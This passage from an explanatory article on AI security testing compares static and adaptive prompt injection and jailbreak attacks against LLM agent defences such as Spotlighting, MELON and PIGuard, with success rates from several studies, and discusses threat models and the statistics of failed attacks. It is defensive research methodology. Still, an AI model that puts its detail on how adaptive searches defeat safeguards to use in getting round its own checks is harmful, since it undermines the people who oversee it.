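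The 1% static success rate comes from Spotlighting on a 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, a model that already resisted static injections well. The rate on this model was only 5% without Spotlighting, so most of the apparent robustness was there without the defence. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attacks succeeded in 28% of cases with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so even a static test would have shown that the defence did little. Adaptive search succeeded at least 95% of the time against both prompting defences on three of the four models, but on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini it succeeded only 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching.

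The human attackers were over 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, search succeeded in 69% and the participants together in 100%. This comparison favours the participants, because up to several hundred people worked on a scenario that search attempted once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and search did better than the other two.

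### Effort and adaptation

The static attack in the AgentDojo comparison used a single template, while the search attack could try 800 texts per scenario. Some of the increase in success rate would therefore occur even without a defence to adapt to. Nasr and colleagues also ran both attacks on undefended models, so this can be checked. The table gives the attacks' success rates in percent.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
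|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

Switching from the static template to search raises the success rate by 70 points on Gemini and 75 on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A gap of that size may therefore arise because the attacker adapted to the underlying model or just made more attempts, so it is not evidence that the attacker adapted to a defence.

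A better measure is how much a defence reduces each attack's success rate. On Gemini, PIGuard cut the success rate of static attacks from 30% to zero, but that of search attacks only from 100% to 71%. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

In the static test, the template never worked on GPT-5 Mini even without a defence, so a developer could have added any defence and reported an attack success rate of zero. Against the search attack, Spotlighting reduced the success rate from 75% to 47%, a large drop for a test of about 80 scenarios. Nasr and colleagues say the prompting defences offer no more robustness than the undefended model, which fits the other three models better than GPT-5 Mini. They expect a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini too.

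The study also varied what the attacker knew about MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the agent takes any of the same actions. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the static template succeeded in 23% of cases, search without any description of the defence in 76%, and search with full knowledge of it in 95%. The 19-point gap between the two searches is the study's clearest measurement of how much knowing a defence helps an attacker. The 53-point gap between the template and the uninformed search mixes two effects, since the uninformed attacker made many more attempts and could also learn from how the defended agent responded.

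The contest offers another comparison at similar effort, because the organisers ran the same tasks with and without a defence and did not tell participants that defences might be present. With MELON, the share of successful submissions fell on five of six models, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%. With PromptGuard, it rose on five of six, though PromptGuard probably didn't help the attackers. The scoring rewarded short attacks, so people who had found one that worked kept submitting shorter versions, and these repeats would raise the success rate more in challenges where they were more common. The figures are therefore too noisy to show how much the defences helped.

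Comparing a strong attack on a defended model with a weak one on an undefended model can even make a defence look harmful. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on two types of agent. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time in every case, which was more often than the original attacks had succeeded against undefended agents. But the adaptive attacks might succeed even more often against undefended agents, so these results don't show that removing the defences would make the agents safer.

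An experiment could isolate the effect of adaptation by giving two attackers the same method and budget, letting one practise on the undefended model and the other on the defended one, and scoring both on the defended model. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a test with the first kind of attacker, who knows the model but has never encountered the defence. They optimised attacks against Gemini 2.0 without a defence, then added each defence and measured how often the same attacks still worked. An experiment can also vary effort separately, as *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) did by testing nine image defences against adaptive black-box attackers of different strengths.

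### A smaller gap on smaller models

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares static and adaptive attacks on seven defences, again using AgentDojo. For each defence, it takes the highest success rate among five static attacks and the highest among six adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, these rates averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones across the defences. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

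He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases, but ran the adaptive ones on only 40 because they were resource-intensive. They chose these 40 because at least one simple static attack already worked on them when the model had no defence. These cases were easier targets, so the adaptive attacks would succeed more often than the static ones even if adaptation added nothing.

Their results for the undefended models help correct for this, since those models were tested on the same two sets of cases. The defence rows in the table are averages over all seven defences, in percent.

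| | Qwen3-4B, static | Qwen3-4B, adaptive | Llama 3.1 8B, static | Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, strongest attack | 46.2 | 57.5 | 30.5 | 35.0 |
| Seven defences, strongest attack | 21.7 | 41.8 | 12.4 | 23.9 |
| No defence, average attack | 33.3 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 14.2 |
| Seven defences, average attack | 12.9 | 23.9 | 6.2 | 12.6 |

On Qwen, the strongest attack gained 11 points without a defence, more than half of the 20-point gap. In relative terms, the defences reduced the strongest attack's success on Qwen by 53% in the static test and 27% in the adaptive one, and on Llama by 59% and 32%. The static test therefore made the defences look about twice as effective as they were against these adaptive attacks.

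The averages are more informative. Without a defence, the average adaptive attack had about the same success rate on its 40 cases as the average static attack had on its 420. With a defence, its success rate was roughly twice the static attack's on both models. Greater effort and easier cases are unlikely to explain the doubling, because they should have raised success on the undefended models too. But the adaptive attacks could have done better simply because they were new. The defences' developers knew attacks much like the static ones and in several cases had trained on them, so a new attack that never adapted might have done just as well.

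A static test can also lead people to pick the wrong defence. On Qwen, PIGuard had the lowest average attack success rate of the seven defences under static attacks, 3.3%, but the highest under adaptive ones, 33.8%, which was slightly worse than no defence. With 40 cases, each case counts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between defences could easily be chance, but a drop from first place to last is hard to explain that way.

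These adaptive attackers were also fairly weak. The search used at most 200 queries per case, and a 4-billion-parameter model rewrote the attacks. Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 queries and used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their search succeeded against MetaSecAlign in 96% of cases, compared with 25% in the newer study. The defended models also differed, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the stronger attacker, but the 41.8% may well underestimate what such an attacker would achieve.

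The same caution applies to RETA, the defence that He and colleagues propose, which trains an agent to check whether each action follows from the user's request. Against search, the most successful of the six adaptive attacks, RETA held the success rate on Qwen to 7.5%, or 3 cases in 40. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as about 20%. The developers of the thirteen image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also tested them against their own adaptive attacks.

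### Attacks written for a particular model

In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, ran a simpler test on an agent that used the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This model resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for the model, and the strongest succeeded in 81%.

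The teams developed the attacks on some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workspace and measured success on others, so the 81% does not come from tuning an attack to the test cases. The attacks also worked in the three other simulated environments, which suggests that they exploited a weakness of the model rather than of one environment. A static test that included these finished attacks would have given a realistic result for this model, but only because the teams had first studied the model. CAISI did not measure how well equally skilled people would have done without access to the new model, so this result also does not separate the effect of effort from that of adaptation.

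Recent models resist attacks much better, but a gap between static and adaptive attacks remains. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. The static attacks disguised each request in six fixed ways, such as encoding the text, and succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 80 of 46,956 attempts, or 0.17%. A tree search, in which an attacking model revises its prompts in response to the answers, succeeded for 8.5% of requests.

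These two percentages aren't directly comparable, because each request received six static attempts but only one tree search. Static attacks succeeded on at most 1.0% of requests, which assumes that all 80 successes were on different requests. The adaptive rate is therefore at least eight times the static rate, rather than the fifty times suggested by the raw percentages. For Claude Fable 5, static attacks succeeded on at most 0.2% of requests and the tree search on 5.0%.

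A third type of attack, between these two, rephrases the request persuasively once, without seeing any response from the model. It succeeded for 3.0% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.4% against Fable 5, so most of the tree search's success against these models depended on something that a single attempt lacked. But against the newer Fable 5.1, it succeeded for 7.6%, compared with 8.8% for the tree search. An attack that never adapts can thus do nearly as well as one that does, if the model's training has not prepared it for that style of request. Franco did not run the encoded requests against Fable 5.1 and used a different attacking model there, so the differences in results between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are partly due to the change of attacker.

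More searching added little in these experiments. Most successful searches needed only one or two revisions. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the median successful search against Gemini took between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence, so many of the attacks would have worked with a tenth of the 800 queries allowed.

Adaptive tests can also overstate an attacker's success. A search that maximises a score will also find mistakes in the program that assigns it. Nasr and colleagues saw their reinforcement-learning attacker raise its score in ways that were uninformative about the defence, and they checked all successful attacks by hand. Franco had five other language models review each apparent success and counted it only if at least four agreed. For one adaptive method used against Opus 4.8, this review confirmed only 15.5% of the successes flagged by the automatic scorer. A static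 attack cannot steer towards such mistakes because it does not learn from the scorer.

### Which defences and attacks enter the comparison

Nasr and colleagues chose their 12 defences to cover a range of techniques, not at random, and a paper that breaks many defences is easier to publish than one that doesn't. We therefore can't infer from their results what share of all defences would fail. The same objection applies to the image studies, though reviewers at a selective conference had accepted the nine defences from 2018, so those were probably not the weakest of their time.

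The selection also left out plan-then-execute defences, a promising group that includes CaMeL. In these, the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted data, so injected text cannot add an action to the plan. Nasr et al. skipped them because the attack would be guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. He et al. also left them out, arguing that current benchmarks do not allow a fair comparison. Such defences suit only some tasks, since an agent that has to read an email to find out what to do next can't plan everything beforehand. But where they apply, their security does not depend on recognising an attack, so an attacker gains much less by rewording one.

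The size of the gap also depends on which static attacks are used. No common benchmark covers all 12 defences, so Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each developer's own test procedure, and they warn against comparing the figures across defences. Even within AgentDojo, the five static attacks that He and colleagues ran against undefended Qwen had success rates ranging from 25% to 46%. Testing with only the weakest attack makes a model look more robust, so a gap measured from that result will be larger.

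How well a fixed test set measures robustness also depends on which model people wrote the attacks for. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the reverse. A fixed set of attacks that worked on an older, less robust model will therefore tend to overstate the robustness of a stronger successor, while a set that worked on the most robust model available can still expose weaknesses in the rest.

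## How to evaluate a model whose attackers will adapt

Collecting newer attacks keeps a test set up to date, but the people who made them were trying to beat some other model. To learn how a model will do against people trying to beat it, the defender has to let someone attack it and then observe how the attacks and defenses change in response to each other.

The threshold filter shows how much an evaluation depends on the choice of test. Legitimate mail scores 0.2, spam scores 0.8, and the filter blocks everything at or above a threshold. Spammers can lower their scores by up to 0.4, but do so only if it gets a message through. The table compares four rules for setting the threshold. Its last column assumes that spammers can lower their scores by up to 0.5 instead.

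| Rule for the threshold | Spam missed on old test data | Rounds out of 100 in which spam gets through | The same, if spammers can lower their scores by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | none | 100 | 100 |
| Starts at 0.5, retrained on the latest round | none | 50 | 67 |
| Starts at 0.5, then midway between legitimate mail and the lowest-scoring spam so far | none | 1 | 2 |
| Fixed at 0.35 | none | 0 | 100 |

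No rule blocks legitimate mail. The rules all perform the same on the old data but very differently once spammers respond. Their ranking also depends on what the tester assumes about the spammers. A fixed threshold of 0.35 is the best rule in one column and ties for worst in the next, while the rule that remembers past attacks loses only one more round in the second column than in the first.

### The attacker's goal, means and knowledge

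A test starts with a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim that the defence works.

The attacker's goal determines which errors a tester should count. Most spammers want their messages to arrive, but Barreno and colleagues describe a merchant who wants an intrusion detector to block traffic to a competitor's shop. That attack succeeds when the detector blocks legitimate traffic, so a tester who counts only missed attacks would not notice it.

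The application should determine which changes the attacker may make. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must get past a program that recognises copyrighted video. The match must stay watchable, but viewers will tolerate cropping or a recording of a television screen. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real application in which attackers needed their changes to be unnoticeable, yet nearly all the defence papers they surveyed allowed only small changes.

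Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep some information secret, as cryptographers do with keys, if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. The hidden features in Predict-Detect, the drift detector with two classifiers, probably don't meet this standard, because a defender has a limited number of informative features and can't easily replace half of them once attackers know which they are.

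The threat model should also state a budget, such as the number of queries, accounts or working days the attacker can afford.

### Freezing the defence before the attack

In an evaluation, the attacker has to choose his method after the defender has fixed the model. Gilmer and colleagues explain that if the attacker chooses his method without reference to the model, the method produces inputs from some fixed distribution, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. The defender can't do that if the method depends on the model's parameters.

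When Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen image defences, they first read each paper and its source code for reasons the defence might fail. They then built an objective function on which gradient descent could succeed, chose a way to optimise it, ran the attack, and used what they learned to design the next one. A tester can follow the same steps with a spam filter or a language model, though the search method will differ.

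Developers find it hard to attack their own defences. Carlini and colleagues warn that after putting so much effort into a defence, developers can easily take the failure of a standard attack as proof that the defence works. They recommend releasing the source code and the trained model so that others can try to break it. This would also save a lot of labour, because the researchers who re-tested the defences from ICLR 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

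### Success against effort

Suppose attackers achieve 5% of their goals against defence A within ten queries and 90% within 1,000, compared with 20% and 30% against defence B. A is better for a service that closes accounts after ten suspicious queries, but B is better for one that anyone can query without limit. Reporting a single success rate hides this difference. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the attacker's budget, which for images is usually the size of the permitted change.

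For each goal, the tester should count the strongest attack, as in the per-image rate that Athalye and colleagues recommend. Write s(a, g) = 1 if attack a achieves goal g and 0 if it doesn't. The success rate over n goals is then

(1/n) · Σ_g max_a s(a, g).

Taking the maximum over attacks also magnifies scoring errors. If ten attacks are useless but the scoring program has an independent 2% chance of wrongly marking each one as a success, 18% of the goals will appear achieved. The tester should check apparent successes before counting them.

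Testing a defence that responds at random requires repeated attempts with the same input. If the defence blocks a given text nine times out of ten, an attacker who sends it ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to such an attacker and is often unnecessary for robustness. It advises developers to avoid randomness where possible.

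### The cost to honest users

A spam filter that blocks everything stops every attack but is useless, so the tester also has to measure false alarms. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. With 100 harmless items for every attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches.

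Many defences also make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a defence raises the error rate on ordinary inputs by c and lowers it on attackers' inputs by b. If attackers send a share q of all inputs, the defence reduces the total number of errors when

q > c / (b + c).

A defence that lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points on ordinary inputs and raises it by 40 on attacks breaks even when 4.8% of inputs are attacks. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of three image classifiers in which one defence was better than no defence only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another defence was not the best choice at any attack rate.

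The formula treats all errors as equally harmful. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as an error on an ordinary input, the defender can multiply b by ten, which lowers the first break-even share to 0.5%. Knowing q in advance is harder, because attackers send more of what works. A defender who measures q while a good defence is running may conclude that he no longer needs it.

### Several rounds

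Defenders retrain after an attack, and attackers respond to the retrained model, so the test should continue past the first successful attack. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* that delaying attacks, detecting them and recovering from them are equally important, but that most research on secure classifiers looks only at delaying them. To measure all three, a tester can record how much effort each new attack takes, how soon the defender notices it, how many labels the defender needs, and how well the retrained model performs.

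Stopping a test too early can lead to the wrong conclusion. The filter that retrains on the latest round misses all spam in the first round and blocks all of it in the second. A tester who stopped there would think retraining had solved the problem. It is safer to continue until the results repeat or the attackers stop making progress.

Each rule also needs its own run from the beginning. Scoring a threshold of 0.35 on spam written to evade a different filter would leave out how spammers respond to 0.35, a mistake that policy regret avoids.

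Simulating both the attacker and the defender makes it practical to test many rounds of attack and defence. *Ares* (2022) represents them as two agents with opposing objectives, each trained by reinforcement learning. The results depend on how well the simulated attacker learns, since a poor learner will make any defence look strong.

### Splitting the data by time

Legitimate inputs change too, so the tester should split the data by time, as Pendlebury and colleagues did with Android malware. Arp and colleagues call ignoring the order of the data temporal snooping. They checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common faults and found at least three in every paper. Data snooping, which includes temporal snooping and other uses of information unavailable in practice, was at least partly present in 73% of the papers. Sampling bias was present in 90%, and an inappropriate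 threat model in more than half.

One of their experiments shows how sampling bias can hide a weakness that attackers could exploit. They trained the malware classifier DREBIN on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app markets, and it caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, it caught 84.6%. The web address of Google Play was one of the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless, so the classifier had partly learned to tell which shop an app came from. A malware author can easily add that address to an app.

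Arp and colleagues also say that testers must not remove items with uncertain labels from the test data. Pendlebury and colleagues had removed apps that only a few antivirus engines flagged.

A test set split by time can't include attackers' reactions to a model that didn't exist when the data was collected, so the defender also needs the attack rounds.

### What a failed attack proves

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt has probability p of success, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. This is below 5% whenever p is above 1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 1%. After n attempts with no successes, the upper limit on p is about 3/n at the same confidence level.

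Even if all of a tester's attacks fail, as with the 6,000 failed emails in the public challenge, an attacker who makes as many attempts could still succeed. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with m attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding even once, the tester needs about 58m failures with no successes. That means 584 failures for an attacker with ten attempts, and 584,000 for one with 10,000.

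The attempts also have to be independent. If the 300 attempts consist of ten variations on each of 30 ideas, and all variations of an idea succeed or fail together, the effective number of attempts is 30 and the limit rises to 9.5%. In an adaptive search, each query builds on the previous ones, so the whole search counts as a single attempt.

Even if the attempts are independent, p applies only to one way of generating attacks. The calculation assumes, as it does for a test set of messages, that future cases come from the same source. An attacker with a new method has a different p, and the 300 failures don't bound it.

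A deliberate search for failures is still much better evidence than random testing. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but someone searching for one may find it quickly. If a powerful attacker tries to cause a failure and can't, Carlini and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that chance won't cause one either.

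That evidence depends on the attack working properly, and attacks often fail because of a mistake in the attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks, including these:

- Remove the limit on how much the attacker may change. He should then always succeed, if only by replacing the input with one from another class.
- Double the number of search steps. If this raises the success rate, the original search was too short.
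- Compare attackers with different knowledge. One who knows more should do at least as well, because he can ignore what he knows. Gilmer and colleagues call the opposite result hardness inversion and treat it as a sign of an incomplete test.
- Run a newly designed attack on a defence that others have already broken. If it fails there too, the attack is probably at fault.

Passing all the checks does not make a test complete. Carlini and colleagues expect that some completely ineffective defences would satisfy their whole list.

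### Certified guarantees

A proof can cover attacks nobody has thought of. Certified defences such as randomised smoothing rule out any error caused by changing a given input by less than some size ε. Carlini and colleagues prefer such proofs to tests where possible, but stress that a proof covers only a specific set of examples.

To predict accuracy on future inputs, the defender has to return to sampling. If he can certify 6,000 of 10,000 randomly drawn test images, Hoeffding's inequality implies that he can certify about 60% of fresh images from the same distribution, give or take 1.4 percentage points. The certificate covers any change within ε, so an attacker who has to start from a random image can't push the accuracy below that. But the forecast assumes that the attacker doesn't choose the starting image, and one who can choose will pick it from the other 40%.

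A certificate's guarantee is further limited by how it measures the size of a change. Gilmer and colleagues point out that people hardly notice when an image shifts by one pixel, but for most images this is a large change by the usual measures, so a certificate for small changes would not cover it. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues reported that the best defences without proofs often had an estimated robustness orders of magnitude greater than certified ones, though such estimates can be wrong.

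### How strong the test attacker should be

Carlini and colleagues want testers to assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker who knows everything about the defence and takes as long as he needs. They see no reason to test a defence against an attacker who doesn't know about it. If a defence withstands an attacker with full knowledge, it also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse doesn't follow. Arp and colleagues likewise recommend white-box attacks where possible, and Barreno and colleagues would rather overestimate the attacker than underestimate him.

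Gilmer and colleagues object that much of this work protects against attacks no one has a reason to make. The practitioners who found that most real attacks are simple would probably agree. For example, someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and always works. A website that bans users after their first forbidden upload can reasonably assume that an attacker can make only a few queries.

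Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that anyone can test reliably against an ideal attacker. Finding the worst small change to an image is NP-hard in general, so testers rely on approximate searches, and later researchers keep finding better ones. They propose testing models on several families of changes that preserve an image's content, and keeping some families out of training to stand in for unforeseen attacks. They consider this more reliable than searching for the worst case, but still limited. It does not let the attacker respond to the model, so it would miss attacks designed for that model.

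The two positions are closer than they seem, and Goodfellow co-wrote both papers. Carlini and colleagues agree that limits on pixel changes do not match real threats well, and they ask that the threat model of a security defence describe a realistic adversary. Most of the disagreement disappears if we separate what the attacker knows from what he may do. The standard attacker in image research knows everything about the model but may make only tiny changes, so he knows more than most real attackers but can do less.

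Testing a defence only against small pixel changes can hide its weaknesses. One defence for a handwritten-digit classifier had survived many such attacks, but the classifier's accuracy fell to zero when Gilmer and colleagues changed the background as much as they liked and left the digit alone.

A defender can therefore combine the two recommendations. He should assume that the attacker knows the defence, because secrets leak, and a defence that depends on them may then fail against everyone at once. He should base the attacker's permitted changes and budget on the application. If robustness against a fully informed attacker reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs too much, he can use the break-even share to decide whether a weaker defence would be better. If he has little time for testing, he should start with simple attacks, since a defence that fails against those will not stop a more skilled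 attacker under the same limits.

Recent guidance fits this approach. NIST's 2025 taxonomy, AI 100-2, classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which make up most of a threat model. NIST intends it as a common language for future standards and practice guides, so testers still have to choose their own attacks and budgets. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) refers researchers to the established literature on adaptive adversaries and to Arp and colleagues' list of faults. It recommends reading that list before designing an experiment and considers a week spent this way more useful than any amount of additional tuning.

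### Why language models are harder to test

Much of this procedure assumes that the tester can recognise a successful attack and define what the attacker may do. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that both are harder for language models than for classifiers. A classifier that labels a cat as a dog has clearly made a mistake, but there is no formal definition of a harmful answer. Testers usually use another language model as the judge. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless, and attackers can fool the judges too.

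A judge can also miss the same harmful answers as the defence. Suppose a filter removes every answer that the judge would label harmful, but both miss the same 20% of harmful answers. The tester would measure an attack success rate of zero, although that 20% would still reach the attacker.

It is also hard to set a sensible limit on the attacker's input. In image research, the limit ensures that the correct label stays the same, because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack. A language model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb however the user phrases the request, so researchers let attackers write anything. The space of possible texts is too large to search thoroughly, and Rando and colleagues report that people still found better attacks than automated methods did. They also see little hope for certified defences like those for images without a limited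 set of changes and a precise definition of failure.

Companies often update their models without announcing it, so outside researchers who get a different result on a second test can't tell whether the attack or the model has changed. The developer can avoid this problem by keeping each tested version.

Some attack goals are much easier to score than others. In a prompt injection test, a program can check without a judge whether the agent sent the email the attacker asked for. Testers of agents can therefore define most goals as actions that leave a record. Even then, Rando and colleagues warn against reading too much into falling attack success rates. They accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but think resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved.
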